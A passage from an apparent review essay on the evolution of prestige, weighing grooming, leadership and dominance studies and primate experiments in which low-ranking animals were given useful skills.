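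This flexibility fits Chapais's third claim, that power comes from dependence, since the animals groom higher-ranking ones when they need something from them. It fits less well with the idea that high rank is attractive in itself. It also makes grooming a poor guide to ancestry, because a difference in diet alone may lead closely related species to groom differently.

### Attraction, appeasement or trade

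A subordinate who grooms a powerful female might like her, want something in return, or fear being bitten. Liking and trading can go together, since people often enjoy the company of generous friends without calculating what they gain, and natural selection could have favoured that enjoyment because it led to beneficial friendships. Fear is a more serious challenge to Chapais's account, because a subordinate who grooms only out of fear is deferring to dominance rather than to anything like prestige.

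High-ranking animals usually have the power both to help and to hurt others, so observing that animals groom those ranked above them cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter would have to change one power without changing the other. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Change | If groomers are attracted | If they are appeasing | If they are trading |
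|---|---|---|---|
| A high-ranking female lives behind mesh: others can groom her but she can never attack them | Grooming continues | Grooming declines as they learn that they are safe | Grooming continues if she can still repay it |
| She gains access to extra food that she can share, with no change in her power to hurt | Grooming increases and outlasts the food for a while | Little change | Grooming increases, then stops soon after the food does |
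| She has just attacked the groomer | Grooming stays the same or falls | Grooming rises | Little change |
| Another companion begins to offer the same benefits for less grooming | Established friends stay loyal for some time | Little change | Groomers soon switch |

The mesh experiment would need to last for weeks, because a monkey who expected to meet the dominant female in the open the next day would still have a reason to appease her.

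Some upward grooming is probably appeasement. In the rat experiment, researchers treated the animals so that dominant and subordinate partners needed grooming equally. Rats groomed the dominant partners more, whether or not those partners had cooperated with them before. We would not expect this from a trade, and the researchers suggest that dominant rats may have coerced their partners. They also mention that among wild Barbary macaques, a subordinate victim who fails to groom the aggressor directly after a fight receives more aggression.

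But fear does not fully explain why females groom up the hierarchy. The dominant female capuchins attacked their most frequent groomers as much as anyone else, although with only 36 pairs of dominant and subordinate females, Tiddi and colleagues could have missed a small reduction in aggression. Roubová, Konečná and colleagues (2015), in *Whom to Groom and for What?*, studied 17 female Barbary macaques living in semi-free conditions. These females also groomed up the hierarchy, and the researchers found no sign that grooming reduced aggression or increased tolerance during feeding. The macaques may have liked high-ranking companions, or they may have received some benefit that the researchers did not measure.

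The capuchins' reward of tolerance at food is hard to interpret. A dominant female who lets a subordinate eat beside her gives her a benefit, but she is also refraining from chasing her away. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his shop alone gets a similar benefit, and we would not say that the gang had prestige with him. Friendship could also produce the same result without any exchange, since animals that like each other will both groom and eat together. Support against a third animal would be better evidence for proto-prestige, because the groomer would gain something she would not have had if the dominant female did not exist. But the capuchin females did not seem to exchange grooming for support, and Schino found a weak correlation between the two across species.

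*Generous Leaders and Selfish Underdogs* (2010) reports an experiment in which high-ranking long-tailed macaques provided benefits to unrelated companions, while low-ranking ones withheld them. Giving depended on the giver's own rank in the group, not on whether the partner ranked above or below her. The result supports Chapais's view that high-ranking animals can be worth associating with. But it also suggests that subordinates had no general wish to please their superiors, since such a wish should have made them more generous to partners above them than to partners below them.

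Together, these studies make it likely that many monkeys seek out high-ranking companions not only for safety, but they do not establish that the monkeys feel anything like admiration.

### Admiring someone who cannot hurt you

Critics of Chapais can accept that monkeys are attracted to powerful companions and still deny that this attraction is an early form of prestige. A powerful monkey can protect her friends because she or her family can hurt their enemies. Her tolerance of others at food is valuable only because she could drive them away. If every benefit she offers comes from coercive rank, the attraction might just be a friendly aspect of dominance.

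Chapais's first claim suggests a reply, which is that fighting is a skill and a strong defender provides companions with a service, much as a good hunter does. Ethnographers report that some foraging peoples respect able fighters, and formidable people can win willing followers by using their strength on the group's behalf. The reply works well for protection but badly for tolerance at food, where the animal offering the benefit is also the source of the danger. It also doesn't help predict how monkeys would treat a skilled but weak companion, which researchers have studied by training low-ranking animals to obtain food for the group.

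People can admire an old canoe-builder who can barely walk. If they inherited that feeling from group-living monkeys, at least four things would have had to change.

First, people must be able to value the builder's skill separately from his rank. A monkey that usually gets help from high-ranking companions could treat rank as a sign of usefulness and so overlook the builder. The shift to valuing skill separately may not have required any genetic evolution. An animal that learns from experience who brings it benefits could come to value a weak companion, if that companion had benefits to give and could hold on to them.

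A weak monkey may also struggle to keep the food its skill produces. If it opens ten nuts and a stronger monkey takes eight, the stronger one gets most of the benefit of the skill without grooming anyone. A strong man can also seize a canoe, but he cannot seize the knowledge of how to build the next one, so he has to keep the builder willing. As skills became harder to steal, strong individuals would have had more reason to be polite to weak ones. Cumulative culture would have brought this about by changing circumstances more than psychology.

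People must also be able to defer to the builder on one matter while outranking him on others. A village leader may take the builder's orders in the boatyard and expect him to listen at a meeting that evening. Seyfarth's model has only one ranking, and a female's position in it determines how she fares with every partner. Humans have to keep track of many rankings and switch between them. Chapais's fifth claim assumes this ability, but an old feeling of attraction alone does not provide it.

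Lastly, attraction has to lead to learning. A monkey who grooms a strong ally can get the full benefit of the alliance without studying how she fights, whereas the builder's apprentices have to watch him, copy him and remember what he tells them. Vermande and Sterck distinguish affiliative behaviour, such as grooming, from leading by example, where others follow an individual's example because it promises success. They find plenty of evidence that affiliation helps primates and children get resources, but only initial evidence that leading by example does. So a primate could be good at making powerful friends without learning from them.

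Gervais and Fessler also suggest that humans, unlike most other species, may have evolved a higher starting level of respect for others and a readiness to form an attitude towards someone from a single cue. A monkey may need many encounters to learn that a companion is useful, while a person visiting a village can respect a canoe builder as soon as they see one good canoe, or see the villagers fall silent when he speaks.

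The first two changes would need little beyond an old attraction, an ability to learn and skills that nobody can steal. Copying an expert's technique and using strangers' deference as a guide are harder to derive from grooming, and they are what Henrich and Gil-White's theory explains best. Even if Chapais is right about the attraction, selection would still have had to make people good at learning from the experts they befriended.

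## The view that people defer for benefits of any kind

A canoe-builder has apprentices who want to learn his craft and customers who only want a canoe. Both may speak of him with respect and do him favours. Information goods theory explains the apprentices' behaviour better than the customers'. On a broader view, both groups treat him well because he can benefit them and they cannot easily force him to. Knowledge is then one of many benefits for which people defer, and a species could have prestige without cumulative culture.

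### Power from benefits that nobody can seize

The builder has leverage even over a chief who could threaten him, because an unwilling builder can work slowly or leave a hidden flaw in the hull.

Low-ranking animals can have leverage too. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022) explain in *Dominance in Humans* that a dominant animal may rely on subordinates for grooming, for warning of predators or for help against a rival group. Subordinates can harm it by withholding these benefits or leaving. Where many animals have leverage, aggression is less one-sided, opponents make peace more often, and high rank brings a smaller advantage.

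A calculation with invented figures shows when deferring to someone with leverage is worthwhile. Suppose that a cure is worth ten days of a patient's work, and that a healer comes promptly to 90% of the people who have treated her well but to only 60% of the rest. Treating her well is then worth three days' work on average, so a patient who puts one day's work into gifts and help has a net gain of two days. In general, the net gain is B × (p − q) − c, where B is the value of the benefit, p is the chance of getting it with deference, q is the chance without, and c is the value of what is given up by deferring. The benefit could also be meat or support in a fight, and an animal could gain from deferring as long as it could tell which companions provide such things.

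However, leverage does not guarantee respect. If the only pharmacist in a remote town charges ten times the usual price, sick people will pay and may be polite to her face, but they are unlikely to admire her. If benefits are to explain prestige, the explanation therefore has to include a person's willingness to help as well as their ability.

### Leaders who serve and followers who pay

In *The Service-for-Prestige Theory of Leader-Follower Relations*, Price and Van Vugt apply this reasoning to leadership. They treat it as reciprocal altruism, in which each side gives something up to help the other and stops if the other does not help in return. A leader may risk his life at the head of a raid, spend time planning or share his expertise, and followers give him respect in return. Price and Van Vugt argue that followers lose a lot in the long run by showing respect, even if it seems to require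 little more than laughing at the leader's jokes. Followers give way to the leader's interests, and he ends up with food, allies and mates that they could have had themselves.

Among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, people give the most status to those who seem to do the most for the group. Followers can also choose different leaders for different services. The Navajo, for example, had war chiefs, peace chiefs, hunt leaders, diviners who diagnosed illnesses and singers who led ceremonial chants, and a man could honour a war chief without wanting to become one.

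Deference to war leaders is harder to explain as an exchange for benefits than deference to teachers. A hunter can refuse to teach an apprentice who gives him nothing, but a war leader who drives off an enemy protects everyone in the village, including people who refuse to honour him. Each villager would gain by leaving the honouring to others, and if enough did so, the leader would have no reason to continue. Punishing disrespectful villagers might help, but punishing people is also a burden, so each villager would prefer that someone else did it.

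Price and Van Vugt admit that researchers do not agree on how evolution solves such problems. A leader might punish disrespectful followers himself, or reward those who punish them. In either case, people who fail to respect a popular leader should suffer for it. Among the Shuar, people who show more respect for a well-regarded leader receive more respect themselves. This fits the prediction, but it could also happen without punishment if courteous people are respectful to everyone and are well liked for it.

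Prestige also has to be valuable enough to make leading worthwhile. *A Comment on the Service-for-Prestige Theory of Leadership* (2014) lists some disadvantages of leading: leaders may have to take more risks, they may face retaliation from people they punish, and their reputations suffer more when a joint effort fails.

A leader has most reason to serve followers who can leave. Nomadic foragers live in groups of about 20 to 60 and can move away from a bully fairly easily. Price and Van Vugt contrast them with settled communities on the Pacific Northwest coast of America, where salmon supported villages of 500 to 800 people and chiefs were much more powerful. When followers have nowhere to go, a leader can rule by threat instead of serving them. Slaves probably made up 7 to 15% of a typical community on that coast. This is evidence that settled life makes coercion easier, but weaker evidence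 that respected leaders turn into tyrants, because many of the slaves were war captives.

Price and Van Vugt (2014) later proposed, in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, that leadership in the human lineage began as a way to share information and coordinate groups, and became an exchange afterwards. Like Henrich and Gil-White, they place information early in this history, but in their account people could at first have followed someone who knew the way without giving anything in return.

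### Arabian babblers and prestige without culture

Many animals follow knowledgeable companions. Price and Van Vugt mention ravens and elephants that lead their groups to food or water, and honeybees whose dances direct others to a new nest site. But a bee that follows a dance gives the dancer nothing in return, so following a leader is not enough to count as prestige.

The best-known claim of prestige in a distant species concerns Arabian babblers, desert birds that live in groups and raise their young together. The biologist Amotz Zahavi reported that they compete to help. High-ranking birds feed lower-ranking ones and take over guard duty from them, and may turn on a subordinate that tries to feed them. Zahavi argued that helping advertises a bird's good condition, because a bird must be in good condition to give away food or sit on an exposed branch watching for hawks. Its companions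 learn that it would be a dangerous rival or a good partner. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* (Harvey 2014) draws on Zahavi's work for the idea that displays of prestige can sometimes replace displays of dominance in animals that breed cooperatively.

Critics have offered simpler explanations. When Jonathan Wright and his colleagues gave babblers extra food, the birds spent more time on guard, and the researchers saw little sign that they competed to do it. A well-fed bird may keep watch because it has nothing more urgent to do and is safer if it sees a hawk first. The experiment does not rule out Zahavi's account, since well-fed birds are also the most able to show off. Better evidence of prestige would be companions yielding more readily to a bird, or helping it more, because they had seen it guard or give food away.

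Even if Zahavi was right, prestige would do little for most babblers. Harvey argues that in cooperatively breeding animals the top-ranking breeders keep most of the benefits of teamwork, so a helper must accept a small share or risk leaving. Babbler and human prestige would also have evolved separately, because the lineages of birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago and any such system in babblers almost certainly evolved much later. This convergence would show that animals can evolve respect for helpful companions without difficult skills to teach one another.

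### How copying could produce generous leaders

In Price and Van Vugt's service-for-prestige theory, followers honour a leader because he serves them. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd explain generous leaders differently. In their "Big Man" model, followers honour a man for his skill and copy him, and their copying can make it in his interest to be generous.

The model relies on learners' tendency to copy several of a successful person's habits at once. If he builds a neighbour's house or brings food to a feast, some of his followers will too. Henrich and colleagues asked how much cooperation this could produce in tasks where everyone gains if all contribute but each person would gain more by not contributing. They left out punishment, reputation and repeated dealings to isolate the effect of copying.

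Another invented example shows why group size matters. Suppose a day's work on a shared fish trap takes effort worth 1 unit of fish and yields 3 units, which the whole group divides equally. In a group of five, a leader who works alone gets back 0.6 units and so loses 0.4. If each of his four followers has a 25% chance of copying him, one more person works on average, and the leader gets back 1.2 units, a gain of 0.2. In a group of 50, about 12 followers copy him, but each person's work brings him only 0.06 units, so he gets back about 0.8 units and loses about 0.2. He would break even only if each follower had about a 32% chance of copying him.

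Henrich and colleagues used more elaborate models and also found that group size matters. Once copying has spread cooperation, natural selection favours genes that make prestigious leaders more generous, but only in relatively small groups. In large groups, status differences produce cooperation mainly when followers learn from the leader, and deference alone adds little. Someone who works only to please a leader may stop when the leader leaves, without having picked up a habit of working to pass on to others.

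These models show that copying could have produced generous leaders, but not that it did. They also leave out reputation and punishment, so they cannot be used to estimate how much copying adds in a real village, where people gossip and bear grudges. Observing followers would help to separate the two explanations. Followers who are repaying a service should be good to the leader but need not be good to anyone else, whereas followers who are copying him should also become more generous to other people, including some who can do nothing for them.

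### Whether human status has one basis or two

Price and Van Vugt accept that people can gain rank by threats as well as by service, but supporters of the competence-based model of status disagree. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* describes this model as one in which group members roughly agree on how valuable each of them is and give status accordingly. People rise by appearing more able or more committed to the group, and cannot rise by doing things that make them seem less valuable. Someone who is confident but incompetent may therefore gain status for a while, but a bully who benefits nobody should not. In the opposing conflict-based model, status depends on the ability and willingness to hurt others. Henrich, Cheng and others hold that either fear or respect is enough to give someone rank.

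*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) tested these ideas by randomly assigning 191 Canadian students to 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member of a high-scoring group would get $5. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her".

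Students whom their groups rated as dominant seemed influential (a correlation of 0.68), as did those rated as prestigious (0.57). The two ratings were almost unrelated (0.01). Groups liked their prestigious members (0.73), but dominance made no real difference to how much they liked a student (−0.06). Two research assistants who watched videos of the discussions also judged both kinds of student to be influential, so the result does not come only from group members' general impressions of one another.

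The effect on decisions was much smaller. Cheng and colleagues measured influence by how closely the group's final ranking matched each student's private one. Dominance and prestige each had a correlation of 0.17 with this measure, so each accounted for about 3% of the variation. The measure is also imperfect, because a student with typical opinions could match the final ranking without persuading anyone.

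It is also doubtful that the experiment produced much fear. The average dominance score was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and strangers sitting at a table for 20 minutes can do each other little harm. Durkee and colleagues point out that the usual dominance scale measures whether someone tries to control others, and a person who takes control of a muddled discussion may be helping the group. They also cite research that followed groups over time, in which dominance gradually lost its effect on status while prestige kept it.

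People who have lived together for years provide a better test. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) studied Tsimane men, measuring dominance by physical formidability and prestige by influence in the community. Both dominant and prestigious men had more surviving children within marriage and more extramarital affairs than their peers. Allies supported them, and competitors deferred to them. But only prestigious men lost fewer children and married women who began having children earlier.

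High-status men did not receive more food from others than their peers did. This counts against any theory in which followers reward prestigious people mainly with food, including the part of Price and Van Vugt's account in which followers give them material resources. Support from allies may be the more important reward.

Zeng and colleagues looked for the same pattern more widely by reanalysing data from 46 studies of 33 non-industrial societies. Men had more surviving children if they were physically formidable (effect size 0.18) or good at hunting (0.30). However, formidability and hunting ability are only rough measures of dominance and prestige. A strong man may be able to clear more land without intimidating anyone, and a good hunter's children may survive because they eat more meat.

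Strength can also win respect. According to Durkee and colleagues, Aaron Lukaszewski and others (2016) found that formidable men gain status because people expect them to handle conflicts within the group and with outsiders in ways that help everyone. This supports the competence-based model if people would stop respecting a strong man once he turned his strength on them.

Durkee and colleagues tried to separate benefits from harm. They asked 2,751 people in 14 countries, mostly students, to rate how 240 behaviours, traits and events would affect a man's or woman's "status and reputation" among peers. The items ranged from "doing work for charity" to "being unreliable". Another 425 people, all in the United States, judged what each item implied about a person's ability or willingness to benefit others, or to harm them.

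Each of the four judgements, taken alone, correlated positively with status. When the researchers put all four into one model, ability and willingness to benefit others both predicted status strongly. Ability to harm had a small effect for men and no reliable effect for women, and willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either. Durkee and colleagues concluded that causing harm does not reliably raise status unless it also brings benefits.

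In *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021) objected that the four judgements overlapped too much for this analysis. If nearly all the tall applicants for a job were also strong, you could not tell from hiring records how much each quality mattered. Cheng and her colleagues reran the analysis with fewer overlapping judgements. In the table, a larger number means a stronger link with status.

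| Judgements in the model | Benefit, men | Harm, men | Benefit, women | Harm, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, entered separately | 0.38 (ability), 0.43 (willingness) | 0.11 (ability), 0.06 (willingness) | 0.60 (ability), 0.28 (willingness) | 0.06 (ability), −0.01 (willingness) |
| Ability and willingness combined | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Ability only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
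| Willingness only | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Harm now mattered for men in every version. For women it mattered in two of the three new versions, but the combined score of 0.04 was too close to zero to be reliable. Benefits remained much more important throughout. In *Status foundations*, a longer reply, Durkee's team handled the overlap in other ways and again found that benefits predicted status better. Both sides therefore agree that benefits matter more, but disagree about whether harm helps predict status once benefits are accounted for.

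Zeng and colleagues objected to the question the raters had answered. It asked about "status and reputation", which makes people think of prestige, and some of the translations used the local word for "prestige" itself. A shopkeeper who obeys a gangster would probably not say that belonging to a gang improves a man's reputation. They also cite a survey of ethnographic records in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of traditional societies. Shamans, for example, are often both respected and feared.

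Studying how people treat their neighbours avoids the problem of wording. Redhead and colleagues had 496 people in four rural Colombian communities play games in which they could give money to named neighbours, take it from them, or punish them by paying to reduce what they had. Players gave more to prestigious people, and took from them and punished them less. They also gave more to dominant people, who had more friends than others did, but took from them and punished them more. Because the neighbours did not learn who had made each decision, fear of revenge is a poor explanation for the gifts. Some players may have valued dominant neighbours as friends or allies, while others took the chance to weaken them.

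Whether status has one basis or two thus depends partly on whether "status" means esteem or getting one's way. Most of the evidence suggests that esteem rests on benefits alone, but people can also get their way by making threats, at least some people and for some time.

Prestige and dominance are hard to separate even in principle, because a dominant person can hand out benefits in order to threaten to stop them later. A landlord might lend money to his tenants so that he can call in the debt if they disobey. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue for distinguishing the two by the kind of exchange, rather than by whether a person provides benefits or imposes costs. An expert who teaches a skill still has it afterwards, whereas a hunter who gives away meat has less. This difference is real, but a teacher's time is limited too, and only a few apprentices can stand close enough to watch. Making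 the difference part of the definition of prestige would also exclude the grateful customer and the protected villager from the start.

### Why present-day status does not reveal its ancestry

Even if people today have two routes to rank, those routes need not have evolved separately. Hands and feet do different jobs, yet largely the same genes build both. Likewise, a single ability to judge how others might affect one's welfare could make a person afraid of a bully and fond of a healer. If fear and respect did evolve separately, respect could still have evolved from proto-prestige rather than from the needs of learners. The low correlation between dominance and prestige in Cheng's groups is compatible with all of these histories.

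A single basis for status would also not prove that humans inherited it from other primates. Chapais and Durkee's team both put competence at the centre of human status, but they disagree about how it came to be there. Chapais traces it to monkeys' attraction to capable companions. Durkee and colleagues say that primate rank depends mainly on fighting ability, and argue that human psychology changed as our ancestors came to depend on one another for tasks such as hunting large game, and as they banded together against bullies. They cite a finding that rank predicts males' reproductive success about 15 times more strongly in other primates than in traditional human societies. That is a large change in the effects of rank, though the feelings behind it could have changed much less.

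People could give the same answers to a questionnaire about status whether their preference for helpful companions was inherited from earlier primates or first evolved in humans.

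## Do other primates give standing to skilled individuals?

The fact that monkeys groom higher-ranking animals cannot show whether they value competence, because high-ranking animals can usually hurt as well as help. To separate the two, several research teams gave a useful skill to an animal that could not threaten most of its group, then recorded whether its companions treated it differently.

The main positions lead to different predictions. If prestige evolved so that learners could copy experts, monkeys that copy poorly should do little for a skilled companion. If animals defer in return for benefits of any kind, they should treat a skilled companion well while it supplies something they want, even if they learn nothing from it. Chapais's prediction is less obvious. Vermande and Sterck summarise him as holding that the skills that win standing in other primates derive from coercive dominance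 or go along with it. Teaching a low-ranking monkey to work a feeder separates skill from dominance, as he thinks culture did for humans. If the group is drawn to her, the attraction primates already had to dominant, skilled individuals can extend to skill alone.

### What would count as prestige in an animal

In *The evolution of prestige*, Lee and Yamamoto translate the ways people treat prestigious individuals into behaviors an observer can count in animals: how many sit near a skilled individual, how much they groom it, how often they copy it, and how often the group moves off when it does.

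Yielding is another sign of standing. Weak macaques give way to strong ones every day, so it would be much stronger evidence that skill earns standing if a strong macaque gave up food or a good seat to a weak but skilful one.

These signs point to prestige only if the skilled animal cannot coerce the others and they keep treating it well long after the immediate reward. Otherwise, they may be attracted only to the reward. The longer the good treatment lasts after the reward, the stronger the evidence for prestige. Grooming a provider an hour after a meal is weak evidence if another meal is due the next day. Grooming her weeks after the feeder has been permanently removed would be much stronger evidence, although the groomers might still hope for its return. Information goods theory does not require the good treatment to continue once the learning is over.

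### Low-ranking monkeys that could feed the group

In *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, Stammbach (1988) first made sure that every long-tailed macaque in a colony could get food by pulling a single lever. He then divided his work among smaller subgroups, and in each he trained one low-ranking monkey to pull three levers in the right order, which released food for the monkey itself and for others. He trained eight of these specialists, one after another.

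At first, high-ranking monkeys chased the specialist away from the food. Over the trials they began to hold back, and soon they could sit close by while the specialist worked. Some monkeys followed the specialist towards the levers or ran ahead of it, apparently because they had learned what it was about to do.

The other monkeys groomed the specialists more and stayed near them even in the second phase of each trial, when the apparatus gave no food. But only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey showed all the changes Stammbach had predicted. In most of the pairs that became friendlier, grooming or closeness increased with how much food the companion had gained from the specialist. This suggests that the monkeys cared about the food they received, since one that watched the whole performance but ate little had just as much reason to be impressed by the specialist's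 skill. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because monkeys that got on well with the specialist may have been able to sit closer and eat more.

The high-ranking monkeys' restraint is the closest thing to yielding in this experiment. But a monkey that chases the specialist off gets no food, so it could learn to hold back without regarding the specialist any differently. Stammbach concluded that monkeys know something about one another's abilities, a more modest claim than that specialists rise in rank.

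Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, tried something similar with two free-ranging groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa. *Monkeynomics* (Yong, 2009) reports that after seven months of observation, the researchers put out a container of five apple pieces, which the monkeys could see through a mesh but could not reach. They taught one low-ranking female in each group to touch the lid, and a researcher then opened it by remote control.

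Before the experiment, these females had spent much more time grooming others than being groomed. Once they could produce apples, they received more grooming than they gave. According to the Dutch research funder's account, *Market value of vervet monkey falls if monopoly is broken* (2009), Fruteau and her colleagues measured grooming in the hour after the food appeared, and the next opening was several days away. The groomers were therefore not just trying to get the next apple sooner.

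The researchers then added a second container, which opened in a different way, and taught a second low-ranking female in each group to open it. These females also received more grooming relative to what they gave, while the original providers lost part of their gain. Ronald Noë, who took part in the study, writes on his research page *Vervet monkeys* that the original providers' grooming ratios fell about halfway back to their starting level.

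Fruteau and colleagues explain the fall in grooming by supply and demand, since a second female could now provide food. A simpler possibility is that the monkeys groomed each female in proportion to what she supplied. The researchers divided the same amount of apple between the two containers, so each female supplied less. On either explanation, grooming depended on food. Pupils might also give a teacher less once a second one is available, but no vervet could have learned this skill by watching, because the lid opened only when a researcher worked the remote control.

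A later part of the vervet research comes closer to testing whether strong animals will yield to a weak one. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a study of New Zealand parrots inspired by the vervet work, describes it. The trained females refused to open the container while any higher-ranking monkey was within about 10 metres. Three, five or eight monkeys outranked the female, depending on the group, and all of them had to stay back at the same time. They learned to stay back one by one, starting with the highest-ranking.

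The high-ranking monkeys made a real concession by keeping away from visible food, but only until the lid opened, when they could come back and eat most of the apple. The females clearly had leverage, but it is much less clear whether the other monkeys respected them for it. A monkey can learn that standing too close keeps the box shut without forming any opinion of the female beside the box.

### One provider, more grooming and more attacks

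A more recent experiment tracked rank and aggression as well as friendly behaviour. Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, studied 169 rhesus macaques in a half-acre outdoor enclosure in California. They trained one female, ranked 43rd of the 83 adults, to pull a lever when a staff member signalled. The lever did nothing, and a researcher released the food by remote control. The team observed the group for four ordinary weeks, then for four weeks in which she provided food once a day.

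| Provider's recorded interactions | Four weeks before | Four weeks as provider |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming received | 12 | 22 |
| Grooming received minus grooming given | 4 | 18 |
| Aggression received | 10 | 36 |
| Submissive displays received | 0 | 7 |
| Submissive displays given | 1 | 6 |
| Huddling with others | 48 | 14 |
| Sitting within arm's reach of others | 49 | 32 |
| Dominance rank | 43rd | 43rd |

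Only 2 of the 22 grooming bouts came within an hour of the box opening, so the provider's groomers do not seem to have groomed her in exchange for each meal. She also had little control over when the food appeared, which gave the other monkeys little reason to bargain with her. Blersch and colleagues suggest that the other monkeys may instead have been building a longer-term bond with an animal that had become more important.

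The statistical evidence for this shift is weak. The reported probability of such a favourable grooming balance arising by chance was 0.048, but that figure counts only differences in her favour. Counting differences in either direction would raise it to about 0.10. Her losses in huddling and closeness were no clearer, because the whole group also huddled less in the second month.

The increase in aggression is much more convincing. The number of monkeys that attacked or threatened her rose from 10 to 26, and a larger share of them outranked her. They may have been enforcing her old rank, or she may have been in their way, since her task required her to stand beside the food.

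The submissive displays are harder to interpret. A rhesus macaque bares its teeth in a silent grin to acknowledge that another animal ranks higher. Blersch and colleagues took the seven displays she received as a sign that lower-ranking monkeys now thought her more powerful. But she also gave more of them, as we would expect if the feeder had just brought her into contact with more monkeys of every rank. Her place in the hierarchy did not change.

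The study had only one provider, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the feeder from those of anything else that happened to her that month. They also did not follow her after the food stopped. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat extra grooming as a general rise in standing, since an animal can be groomed more and attacked more at the same time.

### Lemurs and a single grape

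In all these experiments the skilled monkey fed the others, so they had good reason to be nice to it. Ipek Kulahci and her colleagues at Princeton largely removed that reason. They gave a clear plastic box with one grape in a drawer to each of two free-ranging groups of ring-tailed lemurs on an island off the coast of Georgia, 38 animals in all according to The Wildlife Society's *On Georgia island clever lemurs get all the attention*. They used a single grape because a bunch might have attracted thieves, as Princeton University's *Lessons from lemurs* (2018) explains. A lemur that opened the drawer would probably get to eat the one grape itself.

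In each group of these untrained lemurs, a juvenile was the first to open the drawer, a female in one group and a male in the other. Some of the animals that watched later opened it too. Solvers that were often watched had more companions nearby and received more grooming and other friendly attention than before they learned to open it, although they did not give more in return. These changes continued after the researchers took the box away.

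This is the best evidence so far that a primate can gain social standing from skill. The groomers had not eaten any of the solver's food, and grooming is roughly mutual in most primates, so it is unusual for an animal to receive more without giving more in return. Kulahci suggested that befriending a successful animal gives others more chances to watch and learn from it. This is close to Henrich and Gil-White's explanation of human prestige, but it concerns a species whose ancestors separated from ours more than 60 million years ago.

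But the researchers did not choose which lemurs would learn or which ones others would watch. Lemurs that had approached others in a friendly way more often beforehand were more likely to learn by watching, so sociability and skill went together. An animal that drew many watchers may have been growing more popular for other reasons, and a juvenile's relationships change as it grows up. Comparing each lemur with its own earlier record reduces these problems but does not remove them.

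The lasting effect is also a little hard to explain by learning, because the solver had nothing more to teach about the box once it was gone. Groomers may have expected the solver to be good at other things, or they may have come to like it and kept liking it, as friends do.

The lemurs might also have been drawn to success rather than skill. A researcher could test this by giving a second lemur an unearned grape each day in full view of the group. If the others groomed this lemur as much as the skilled one, they would be responding to the grape. Picking both animals at random would also control for sociability.

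### Skilled macaques without an experimenter

Some long-tailed macaques on Koram Island in Thailand crack open shellfish with stones, while others in the same group do not. In *Network analysis highlights socio-demographic patterns of stone tool-using primates*, Giraud, O’Malley and colleagues (2026) used this difference to look for effects of a skill that no experimenter had introduced. They compared 27 tool users with 15 non-users, using 1,109 hours of observations from 2013 and 2014.

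Tool users did not rank higher than non-users. They were no more central in the grooming network, and about as many partners groomed them. The comparison of how long others groomed them was inconclusive. Non-users preferred to groom one another, but the researchers could not identify why.

The tool users had much less to offer than the trained vervets, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the experiments. Nearly two-thirds of the animals in the comparison had the skill, shellfish and stones were plentiful, and tourists supplied other food. Monkeys could also steal shellfish from each other. Giraud and colleagues describe high-ranking monkeys taking food from lower-ranking tool users, who sometimes had to stop foraging.

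The result also fits the idea that learners give experts benefits only in exchange for access they could not otherwise get. Young monkeys in tool-using species watch older, more proficient animals especially closely, and on an open shore they can do so without permission. The skill may then spread from experts to learners without the experts gaining anything in return.

Giraud and colleagues observed one population when food was plentiful, so tool users might have higher standing where food is scarce or the skill is rarer. Even so, the study shows that primates do not automatically favour skilled companions. The vervets' apples, by contrast, were scarce, and only one female could release them, which is an unusual situation for a monkey.

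### Whom chimpanzees copy

Copying experiments test which individuals animals copy when they can watch more than one. Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees in two captive groups near Atlanta a choice between two females from their own group. One was older, ranked near the top and had successfully introduced new behaviour to the group before, while the other was younger, ranked near the bottom and had no such record.

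In each of two chimpanzee groups, researchers trained two females, one older than the other, to collect plastic tokens and exchange them for food. One female put her tokens in a spotted container and the other used a striped one 10 metres away. The researchers swapped the containers between the groups so that a preference for spots or stripes could not explain the result. Over ten days, the rest of each group could watch both females, who gave equal numbers of demonstrations (33 each in one group and 46 each in the other). In later tests, the chimpanzees put significantly more tokens into the container that the older female had used.

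Both methods were equally easy and earned the same food, so the preference must have had something to do with the females themselves. But the preferred females were older, higher-ranking and more successful in the past, and Horner and colleagues acknowledged that separating these factors would take further experiments. The comparison of individual preferences also included only eight chimpanzees, and some of them may have copied one another, so their choices may not have been independent.

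Horner and colleagues argued that the observers were not simply afraid of the high-ranking female, because they watched her from about the same distance as they watched a young female with no record of success. This is a reasonable point against fear, but it also counts against attraction. If the high-ranking female had prestige, we would expect observers to try to get closer to her than to the young one.

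A cleaner test would pair a low-ranking animal that had often succeeded with a high-ranking one that had not. Lee and Yamamoto cite a study by Rachel Kendal and colleagues (2015) as evidence that chimpanzees choose knowledgeable models over dominant ones, but the study's title, *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals*, includes both. If knowledge matters in addition to rank, chimpanzees can recognise competence in its own right, but they would not necessarily copy a skilled subordinate over a dominant animal.

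According to Lee and Yamamoto, studies found that vervets and brown capuchins did not consistently watch or copy dominant companions. High rank is therefore not enough to make an animal a preferred model, though these findings don't show what is.

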